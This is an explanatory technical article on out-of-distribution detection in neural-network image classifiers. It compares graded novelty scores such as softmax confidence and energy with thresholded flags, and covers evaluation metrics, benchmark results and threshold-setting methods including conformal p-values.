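# Graded and Thresholded Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks

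## Novelty scores, thresholds and the three comparisons behind the question

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Researchers study it mostly on neural networks that classify images, because such a network assigns one of its known classes to any image, even one that belongs to none of them. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and usually flags the input if the score passes a fixed threshold. It is an open question whether a graded measure that combines evidence from many parts of the network, or from many inputs, would detect unfamiliar inputs better than a single score with a single threshold.

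### Why a classifier is confident about a class it does not know

Take a network trained on photographs of trucks, dogs and cats. An image passes through a stack of layers, each made of many units (single neurons or, in image networks, channels that respond to one pattern anywhere in the picture). The list of activations that a layer produces for an image is the layer's representation of that image. The last layer computes one weighted sum of the final representation per class, and these three sums are the logits $z_1, z_2, z_3$. The softmax function converts them to probabilities:

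$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

The network has no fourth output for a bicycle, and its three probabilities must add up to one, so a bicycle receives the label of whichever class it resembles most, probably "truck" because of the wheels. The high confidence comes from the exponential in softmax. If the truck logit exceeds the other two by 5 and 7, softmax gives "truck" a probability of 99.2%, whether the truck logit is very high or just less low than the other two.

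Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that most later work uses, makes this precise by calling a distribution OOD if there are regions that hold a share of its probability arbitrarily close to 1 but almost none of the training distribution's. Photographs of cars are OOD for an animal classifier under this definition.

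Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift means the class is new, as with the bicycle. Covariate shift means the class is familiar but its appearance has changed, as with a truck photographed at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, so a bicycle photographed at night differs on both.

Most work on OOD detection tries to flag only semantic shift. Blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change its class, so users generally want the classifier to label it correctly, not reject it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out exceptions in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A medical classifier, for example, may do better to reject anything that departs from its training images, including familiar conditions imaged with an unfamiliar scanner.

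Researchers also sort OOD test sets by how closely they resemble the training data. For a classifier trained on dogs and cats, images of other animals are near-OOD, while printed digits and patches of texture are far-OOD.

### From a score to a flag

The standard detector has two parts. A scoring function $S$ assigns each input $x$ a novelty score, higher when $x$ looks less like the training data, and a threshold $\lambda$ turns the score into a decision:

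$$G(x) = \begin{cases}\text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

Choosing the threshold $\lambda$ is hard because nobody knows in advance what the OOD inputs will be. Nearly all of the field's new ideas concern the score $S$.

The oldest choice for neural networks is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_i p_i$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It measures confidence, so the novelty score is $1-\max_i p_i$. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits directly. For a network with $K$ classes,

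$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+\dots+e^{z_K}\right)$$

(The general form has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.) Large logits give low energy, so $E$ is a novelty score without modification. Both scores are forms of output confidence because they use only the network's final outputs.

With invented logits for the three-class network, in the order truck, dog, cat, the two scores come out as follows.

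| Input | Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear photograph of a truck (ID) | 9, 4, 2 | 0.992 | −9.01 |
| A bicycle (OOD) | 5, 0, −2 | 0.992 | −5.01 |
| A dog that looks rather like a cat (ID) | 1, 9, 8.8 | 0.550 | −9.60 |

Each bicycle logit is exactly 4 lower than the matching truck logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two images have the same MSP, but their energies differ by 4. The dog has two large logits close together, which makes it the strangest of the three by MSP and the most familiar by energy. A detector that flags any input with MSP below 0.9 would flag the dog and pass the bicycle. One that flags any input with energy above −7 would classify all three correctly.

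Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave one of its own test images an MSP of 1.0 and a house-number image from another dataset an MSP of 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The algebra behind the pattern is short:

$$\log \max_i p_i = E(x) + \max_i z_i$$

Log MSP is the sum of the energy and the largest logit. On ID inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two partly cancel, and MSP loses information that each term has on its own.

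Liu and colleagues also argue that training makes energy a good novelty score, because the usual loss raises the logit of the correct class and so lowers the energy of training images. But adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy by that constant and leaves the loss unchanged. The loss alone therefore does not determine how low the energy of a training image will be, and the case for energy must depend on measurement.

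Energy also has a weakness that *TriScore* (2026) describes. Some classes receive systematically larger logits on ID data, whatever the image. Suppose truck logits run 3 too high. The bicycle's truck logit would then be 8 and its energy −8.00, which is below the threshold of −7, so it would be accepted as ID even though it was no more familiar. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy.

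### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so chance is 50% and a perfect detector reaches 100%. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, not on the choice of threshold. MSP can therefore be useful despite the 91% confidence on noise. In the same experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly received even higher confidence than noise did. The ranking becomes unreliable when the OOD inputs are close to the training data. A network trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper text was 93% confident on average about weblog text, and MSP separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of only 61%.

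FPR95 is a detector's false positive rate at the threshold where its true positive rate is 95%. Which class counts as positive varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, as do Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

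The two conventions can give very different numbers for the same detector. Suppose nine in ten OOD inputs score above every ID input, and the remaining tenth are indistinguishable from ID inputs.

- With ID as positive, the threshold passes 95% of ID inputs and so also 95% of the indistinguishable tenth. FPR95 is 9.5%.
- With OOD as positive, the threshold must catch half of the indistinguishable tenth to reach 95%, which puts it at the ID median. FPR95 is 50%.

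The AUROC is 95% under either convention. Hendrycks and Gimpel prove in one line that swapping the classes never changes it.

One score can also be better than another by FPR95 but worse by AUROC. Liu and colleagues compared MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD sets, treating ID as the positive class. Energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On the texture images, energy improved FPR95 but lowered AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%.

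### The OpenOOD protocol

For years, results from different papers were hard to compare because each used its own networks, OOD sets and tuning. OpenOOD standardizes these choices. It has four benchmarks, each named after its ID data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture in 100 classes), ImageNet-1K (1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K).

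For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, they are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD sets for both are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed images whose content overlapped with the ID classes, including more than 1,200 from Tiny ImageNet. For the ImageNet benchmarks, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and NINCO (5,879 hand-selected images), and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O.

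Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR test sets into near- and far-OOD by image content. This was too ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so there they grouped the sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The finding that near-OOD detection is harder on ImageNet is therefore partly true by construction, because a set was labeled "near" if detectors performed poorly on it.

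Scores such as MSP and energy are post-hoc, meaning they are computed from a trained classifier without changing its weights. OpenOOD runs every post-hoc score on the same networks, a ResNet-18 for the smaller benchmarks and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, so differences in AUROC come from the scores rather than the classifiers. When a method changes the training, the classifier may also affect AUROC. OpenOOD also provides separate validation images for tuning, with OOD classes that do not appear in the test set.

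A change of evaluation protocol can reverse the ranking of two scores. Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly perturbs each image before taking the softmax maximum. On a CIFAR-10 network with cropped Tiny ImageNet images as OOD, ODIN raised the AUROC from MSP's 95.3% to 99.1%. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, its near-OOD AUROC is 82.87%, below MSP's 88.03%. The network, the OOD sets and the tuning all differ between the two experiments, so it is not clear which of them caused the reversal.

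For MSP and energy, Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs, in per cent:

| ID data | MSP, near-OOD | Energy, near-OOD | MSP, far-OOD | Energy, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 87.58 | 90.73 | 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 80.91 | 77.76 | 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 82.50 | 90.13 | 90.86 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 75.89 | 85.23 | 89.47 |

Energy is ahead on far-OOD on every dataset, by a meaningful margin on ImageNet-1K but by less than the variation between training runs on CIFAR-10. On near-OOD it is ahead only on CIFAR-100. Both scores also do worse on the far sets than on the near ones on CIFAR-100, so inputs that look clearly different to a person are not necessarily easy for a detector.

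### Three comparisons

"Graded against thresholded" runs together three choices that a designer can make independently.

One choice is whether a detector passes on a graded score or a yes-or-no flag. AUROC figures are not enough to make this choice, because they are already computed from the graded score. In the invented detector above, reducing the score to a flag at the threshold that passes 95% of ID inputs lowers the AUROC from 95% to 92.75%, with ties counted as half. A flag computed from a score can never hold more information than the score. The lost information is useful if a person reviews the strangest inputs first or another component combines the score with further evidence, but not if the system simply accepts or rejects each input.

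Scores also differ in whether they use one output number or pool evidence over many units. Energy sums over all the class logits, but the largest term dominates the sum. For the truck photograph above, the dog and cat logits together moved the energy by less than 0.01. In Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageNet-1K, the largest logit alone reaches 76.46% on near-OOD and 89.57% on far-OOD, slightly better than energy. So energy's advantage over MSP comes almost entirely from keeping the size of the logits, not from pooling. Testing the effect of pooling requires scores that use the units of the hidden layers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) makes the same distinction, between scores from the logits or softmax and scores from the last hidden representation.

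The remaining choice is whether to judge one input or a batch. If a camera lens fogs slightly, no single image may stand out, but the average score of a thousand images can shift visibly. That shift shows that something has changed, but not which image to distrust. Yang and colleagues mention such collective anomalies but exclude them from their survey, which, like most of the field, deals with single inputs.

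### The argument for a graded, pooled measure

The case for preferring a graded and pooled measure runs as follows.

1. Unfamiliarity comes in degrees.
2. The evidence for it is spread over many units.
3. Thresholding early discards that evidence.
4. Therefore a graded, pooled measure detects unfamiliar inputs better than one thresholded number.

The first premise has good support as a claim about data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, to measure how far OOD datasets lie from the training data, and found near, mid and far groups. Images of house numbers were mid when the training data was CIFAR and far when it was Tiny ImageNet, so the degree depends on the training set as well as the input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that degrees also matter in practice, because some shifted inputs call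 for cleaning, some for discarding and some for retraining the model.

The objection to graded scores is that semantic novelty is all or nothing. A bicycle is not partly a member of {truck, dog, cat}. On this view, a graded score expresses how sure the detector is that an input is novel, not how novel the input is. A single scale also has trouble handling both semantic and covariate shift. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled photographs of known classes to the ID side of ImageNet-1K, the AUROC of MSP on near-OOD fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, because MSP rated many of those photographs as more novel than images of new classes.

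The second premise is an empirical claim about networks that could hold for some OOD inputs and not others. Novelty is dense when many units deviate slightly and sparse when a few deviate strongly. Summing the deviations of all units suits dense novelty, but when novelty is sparse, the ordinary variation of the other units obscures the few strong deviations.

The third premise is true as a statement about information, both inside the network and at its output. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier monitor that recorded the range of each unit on training data and rejected an input if it fell outside all the recorded boxes for its predicted class. One of their replacements counts how many monitored values fall outside their range. This count is graded, but it still reduces each value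 to inside or outside before adding. However, a cut may remove more noise than signal. ReAct, a method that caps unusually high activations before computing a score, reaches 93.67% on far-OOD for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD, against 89.47% for plain energy.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires pooling to gather signal faster than noise, which does not always happen. OpenOOD includes a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances (distances from the class averages, adjusted for the spread of the training activations) from several layers. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, its AUROC is 46.31%, which is worse than chance. MSP, which uses a single output number, reaches 80.27% on the same sets.

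## What a threshold costs and how it is chosen

A detector that must accept or reject each input ultimately compares a single score with a threshold, however many units contribute to that score. The loss from thresholding depends on how the output is used next and how the designer chose the threshold.

### What a cut does to the AUROC

The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it doesn't change under strictly increasing transformations such as doubling every score, taking logarithms of positive scores or replacing each score by its rank. Thresholding can change the AUROC because it maps every score to 0 or 1, which ties all inputs on the same side of the threshold.

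The AUROC of a flag has a simple formula. Let $a$ be the sensitivity (the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags) and $b$ the specificity (the share of ID inputs that it passes). Draw one OOD and one ID input at random. The flag ranks them correctly with probability $ab$. They tie if the detector flags both, with probability $a(1-b)$, or passes both, with probability $(1-a)b$. Counting ties as half,

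$$\text{AUROC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-a)b = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores have the same distribution shifted up by 2. The AUROC then depends on how much of the score the detector outputs.

| Output | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The full score | 92.1% |
| A flag that passes 95% of ID inputs (threshold 1.64) | 79.4% |
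| A flag at the best threshold (1.0) | 84.1% |
| Three levels, with cuts at 0.4 and 1.6 | 88.7% |

Even the best single threshold loses 8 points relative to the graded score. Adding a middle "unsure" level recovers more than half of that loss, so a fairly coarse score keeps most of the benefit of grading.

A graded score always does at least as well as a flag made by thresholding it if a higher score means that an input is more likely to be OOD. Otherwise, the flag can do better. Suppose every OOD input scores 3, while 60% of ID inputs score 1 and 40% score 4. The graded score has an AUROC of 60%. A flag for everything above 2 has an AUROC of 80%, because it ties the 3s and 4s, which the graded score ranks in the wrong order.

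It follows that an experiment showing that a score has a higher AUROC than its own thresholded version has mostly confirmed arithmetic. It provides little evidence about which detector would make better decisions. (Thresholding each unit before pooling is another matter, since the pooled result can still be graded.)

### When a single cut is optimal

A system that has to accept or reject each input immediately needs a yes-or-no rule. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistical testing, shows that the rule that catches the most OOD inputs at a given false alarm rate flags $x$ when the likelihood ratio $P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Here $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the probability densities of ID and OOD inputs.

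Costs determine the threshold. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, a miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, then flagging is cheaper on average when

$$\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > \frac{F(1-\pi)}{M\pi}$$

For this decision, no graded output can do better than thresholding a single score that ranks inputs as the likelihood ratio does. But that ratio depends on $P_{\text{out}}$, which is unknown, and MSP and energy are not guaranteed to produce the same ranking. The theorem therefore doesn't show that thresholding any available score is optimal.

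Chow's rule is based on similar reasoning about ordinary classification errors. Under this rule, a classifier withholds its answer when the probability that its top label is wrong, $1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)$, exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for withholding.

A deployed classifier usually needs to withhold answers for both reasons. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the optimal rule for doing so. It rejects $x$ when

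$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Big(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The constant $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting an ID input, $c_{\text{out}}$ is the cost of accepting an OOD input, and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ is the cost of misclassifying an ID input. Setting $c_{\text{out}}=0$ gives Chow's rule. Setting $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$ makes the misclassification cost zero, which leaves the likelihood ratio test.

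The rule adds two graded scores before applying a single threshold. With $c_{\text{in}}=c_{\text{out}}=0.2$, it rejects when 0.6 times the error chance plus 0.2 times the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.2. A murky photograph with an error chance of 0.25 and a likelihood ratio of 0.4 totals 0.23, so the rule rejects it. Alone, the error chance would trigger a rejection only above 0.33, and the likelihood ratio only above 1. Two separate flags would both be "no" for this photograph, as they would for a clear photograph of a truck, so a system that received only the flags could not treat the two photographs differently.

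Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that thresholding MSP can go arbitrarily wrong. Suppose a network has learned trucks, dogs and cats, but not bicycles. One blurred image has a 30% chance of being each known class and a 10% chance of being a bicycle. Another has a 5% chance of being each known class and an 85% chance of being a bicycle. The network can represent only the relative odds of the classes it knows, so in the ideal case it outputs one third for each class on both images. Both have an MSP of 0.333, and no threshold separates them. Narasimhan and colleagues note that the maximum logit can fail too, because it also contains no information about $P_{\text{out}}$.

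### Base rates, and what the score is still good for

Suppose a detector monitors 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. It catches 95% of the OOD inputs and falsely flags 20% of the ID inputs.

- It correctly flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs.
- It falsely flags 1,980 of the 9,900 ID inputs.
- Only 95 of its 2,075 flags, or 4.6%, are right.

This detector does well by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 96% if its ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so it doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are. For half of the flags to be right while the detector still catches 95% of OOD inputs, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1%.

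The graded score makes the same detector far more useful to a human reviewer. A reviewer who receives only flags and has time for 100 images must choose at random from 2,075, and will find about five OOD images. If the reviewer can sort by score, then under the same normal assumption the top 100 contain about 47. (The example assumes that every input is clearly ID or OOD, which is not true of many benchmark images.)

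The score is also useful when costs or base rates change. Suppose a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The formula above then gives a likelihood ratio threshold of 4.95 if 1% of inputs are OOD, and 0.45 if 10% are. An operator can apply the new threshold to past inputs if they stored the scores, but not if they stored only the flags.

Combining several detectors also requires graded outputs on a common scale. One suitable scale is the p-value, the share of ID validation inputs that look at least as unfamiliar as the input being tested. *DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines seven image classifiers this way. If each classifier flagged inputs at the 5% level and their errors were independent, at least one would flag 30% of ID inputs. DSDE avoids this by using all seven p-values to estimate the share of classifiers for which the input looks ID, then adjusting the threshold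 accordingly. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, at the threshold that passes 95% of ID inputs, the best single classifier accepted 11.07% of OOD inputs and the combination accepted 3.31%. On CIFAR-100, the figure fell from 48.75% to 41.28%. Part of the gain may come from using seven networks instead of one, so these results don't isolate the benefit of applying the threshold after combining the scores.

### One threshold for every kind of OOD input

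The usual way to set a threshold uses only ID data. The designer scores a held-out set of ID inputs and picks the threshold that passes 95% of them. This fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%, but doesn't limit how many OOD inputs get through. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, note that on the OpenOOD benchmark such thresholds can accept between 60% and 96% of OOD inputs. (They count ID as positive, so they call this the false positive rate.)

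Benchmarks partly hide the problem because they evaluate each OOD dataset separately. For example, FPR95 with OOD as positive uses a different threshold for each dataset, set to catch 95% of it. A deployed detector uses one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested what happens when the threshold stays fixed. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, they compared ODIN with SNGP, a network whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process (a statistical model that can express uncertainty about inputs far from its training data). They set one threshold to flag 5% of ID inputs and another to make the two error rates equal, using CIFAR-100 as a validation set.

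| Detector and OOD set | AUROC | OOD missed, 5% of ID flagged | OOD missed, threshold from CIFAR-100 | AUTC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, Tiny ImageNet | 99.11% | 4.30% | 0.46% | 33.57% |
| ODIN, house numbers | 89.90% | 50.92% | 17.00% | 40.41% |
| SNGP, Tiny ImageNet | 97.38% | 14.11% | 3.19% | 26.42% |
| SNGP, house numbers | 99.06% | 4.95% | 0.77% | 18.32% |

At the same false alarm rate, ODIN misses about one in 23 Tiny ImageNet images and half of the house numbers. SNGP does better on house numbers and worse on Tiny ImageNet, so a designer who checked only one of the two OOD sets would choose the wrong detector for the other. The CIFAR-100 threshold greatly reduces misses, but ODIN then flags 19.56% of ID inputs and SNGP flags 16.22%. These rates are close to the 20% in the base-rate example, where fewer than one flag in 20 was correct.

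The table's last column is a measure that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the share of ID inputs flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves. The area under the first curve equals the mean ID score, and the area under the second equals one minus the mean OOD score. So

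$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1-(\text{mean OOD score}-\text{mean ID score})}{2}$$

The AUTC therefore measures only the gap between the average ID score and the average OOD score. A detector that gives every ID input 0.49 and every OOD input 0.51 has a perfect AUROC, but its AUTC is 0.49, barely better than the 0.5 of a random detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that such a detector is fragile because a slight error in the threshold would ruin its performance.

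But the gap depends on how the scores are scaled. Stretching the same scores so that 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 1 lowers the AUTC to a perfect 0 without changing what the detector can distinguish. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that the AUTC weighs both kinds of error equally and discourages calibrated scores. If an input has a 60% chance of being OOD, a calibrated score would be 0.6, but the AUTC rewards pushing scores towards 0 or 1.

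Their results show that a better AUTC need not mean fewer mistakes. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC but misses three times as many OOD images as ODIN when both flag 5% of ID inputs. Within each detector, AUTC did track sensitivity to the threshold. It was higher on the dataset where misses changed most between the two thresholds, which was house numbers for ODIN and Tiny ImageNet for SNGP. They leave open whether a wider gap makes detection more robust on new kinds of OOD input.

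### Stand-ins for the missing OOD data

If real OOD inputs are not available, a designer can tune the threshold on inputs that may resemble them. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, use ID examples that the classifier gets wrong. Their network has an extra output that estimates its confidence, and they warn that small changes in the threshold on this output can greatly change detection quality. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) does much the same for arc welding, choosing the threshold that best separates correct from incorrect predictions on validation data.

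This works to the extent that OOD inputs receive scores like those of mistakes. But the bicycle in the earlier example had a far higher MSP than the dog that looked like a cat, so a threshold tuned to catch likely mistakes such as that dog would miss the bicycle.

Another way to choose a threshold is to treat a known class as new. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023) do this in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection* for networks that learn new classes one after another. They start with a detector that flags an input if its similarity to every known class is more than one standard deviation below that class's training average. Instead of fixing the number of standard deviations at one, they leave out each known class in turn, find the number that would have detected it best, and average the results. They update the average after each new class arrives.

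They compared this estimate with a "cheating" threshold chosen using the actual new class. On handwritten digits with five known classes, the cheating threshold was 1.55 standard deviations and the estimate was 1.56. With seven known classes, the cheating threshold was 0.59 and the estimate was still 1.36. Detection of the new digits was 66% with the cheating threshold and 39% with the estimated one. These figures are averages over ten runs that varied a lot, and the two procedures had by then trained different networks, but the results suggest that the best threshold for past classes can be far from the best one for the next class.

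Detectors can also be tuned on synthetic inputs. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that a detector's performance varies with the dataset used to tune it, and that benchmarks typically assume such a dataset is available. It identifies the use of Gaussian noise images as the only earlier attempt at tuning without one, and proposes adversarially perturbed images as another baseline. Noise images are very different from near-OOD inputs, which are the hardest to detect, so a threshold that catches noise may still miss them.

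### A threshold for each class

A single threshold that flags 5% of all ID inputs can flag some known classes much more often than others, because the distribution of scores can differ from class to class. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) found such differences in the largest logit when they plotted it for the images that standard CIFAR networks assigned to each class.

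The overall false alarm rate depends on how common each class is. Suppose a detector falsely flags 1% of trucks, 4% of dogs and 10% of cats. If the three classes are equally common, the overall rate is 5%. If the mix changes to 10% trucks, 10% dogs and 80% cats, the rate rises to 8.5%, even though the inputs within each class have not changed. This change in class frequencies is called label shift. In simulations with randomly chosen class mixes, Guarrera and colleagues found that false alarm rates spread further from the intended 5% as the mix moved further from the original.

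The deviation in their example was only about one percentage point, but that matters when OOD inputs are rare. In the base-rate example it would add 99 false alarms, almost as many as there are OOD inputs. Guarrera and colleagues also warn that an attacker could send many images of a frequently flagged class to flood the system with false alarms.

A separate threshold for each predicted class keeps the false alarm rate close to 5% when the class mix changes. Each threshold is set to pass 95% of the validation inputs that the network assigns to that class. This leaves fewer examples for estimating each threshold. With 50 validation images per class, two or three images determine where the 5% cut falls.

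Using a separate threshold for each predicted class is equivalent to subtracting that class's threshold from the score and then applying a single threshold of zero. This changes the score itself. The subtraction can reorder inputs from different predicted classes, so it can change the AUROC, unlike applying one increasing transformation to all scores. *TriScore* also corrects for differences in score levels between classes, by subtracting each class's average ID logit.

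### Updating the threshold from expert labels

Vishwakarma and colleagues set the threshold after deployment, when real OOD inputs start to arrive. Their method aims to accept no more than 5% of OOD inputs while sending as few inputs as possible to a human expert.

1. At first the threshold is so strict that the expert labels every input.
2. The method uses the labels to estimate, for each candidate threshold, the share of OOD inputs that it would accept.
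3. It adds a margin for sampling error and moves to the most lenient threshold for which the total is at most 5%.
4. From then on the expert labels every flagged input, plus a random 20% of accepted ones. An OOD input found in this random check counts five times in the estimate, to represent the accepted OOD inputs that the expert did not check.

If the distributions don't change, the method provably stays within the 5% limit, with high probability, at all times after it has seen enough OOD inputs. The experiments used a margin with constants tuned by simulation, because the proven constants can be too conservative in practice, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the reported results.

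The method needs many labels to find a safe threshold. In simulations, it took 1,770 inputs on average when 20% of inputs were OOD and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both figures correspond to about 354 OOD inputs, as do those for the two settings in between. The wait therefore depends on the number of OOD inputs, and in the base-rate example, where 1% of inputs are OOD, the expert would have to label about 35,000 inputs first.

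The correct threshold here depends on the kind of OOD input but not on how common OOD inputs are, because the 5% limit applies only to OOD inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested a change in kind by switching from digits, house numbers and textures to Tiny ImageNet, scenes and CIFAR-100 halfway through. The share of OOD inputs accepted rose above the limit until the estimate adjusted. Using only the most recent labels made the method adapt faster, but a short window left too few examples for the margin to shrink, so the threshold stayed stricter than necessary.

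### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods turn any novelty score into a p-value with a guarantee. They keep a calibration set of $n$ ID inputs that played no part in training. For a new input $x$, the conformal p-value is

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration inputs with a score of at least } S(x)}{n+1}$$

With 999 calibration inputs, of which nine score at least as high as $x$, the p-value is 10/1,000 = 0.01. If $x$ is ID and comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 inputs, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is 1%, whatever the network, the score or the data. Label shift can violate the same-distribution condition.

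The p-value is still graded. It keeps the order of the scores, apart from ties, and has a fixed meaning. However, it controls only false alarms on ID inputs. Random scores would satisfy the same guarantee but, at the 5% level, would detect only 5% of OOD inputs.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. A user has only one set, and the false alarm rate with that set may be higher than the chosen level. With 99 calibration inputs and a 5% level, the actual false alarm rate averages 5% across sets, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. With 999 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though these sometimes detect fewer outliers. They also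 derive an upper bound on the false alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so a user can change the threshold later without losing the guarantee.

Conformal p-values can address the base-rate problem when used with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This procedure keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong, at or below a chosen level $\alpha$. It sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values.

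This requires a large calibration set if OOD inputs are rare. With 10,000 inputs and $\alpha=0.1$, the $k$-th smallest p-value must be at most $k/100{,}000$. The smallest p-value that 999 calibration inputs can produce is 0.001, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least 100. In the example with 100 OOD inputs, it would flag nothing unless the detector ranked nearly all of them above every calibration input.

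*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates a further complication. All of the p-values use the same calibration set, so if the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks a little more novel than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average despite this dependence. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a set of inputs contains any outliers, raises too many false alarms. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, its nominal 5% false alarm rate becomes 20.5%.

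*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes that the Benjamini–Hochberg result also requires the test statistics to be independent. This assumption is reasonable for separate inputs but not for several scores computed from one input, so a detector that combines such scores needs a different argument. A limit on the average share of wrong flags also guarantees little about any one set of flags. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this with simultaneous bounds on the share itself.

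### A detector can rank well and alarm late

Since the AUROC ignores the threshold, the detector with the best AUROC may not be the best one to deploy. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a software agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control, a third of the way through the landings and scored every time step.

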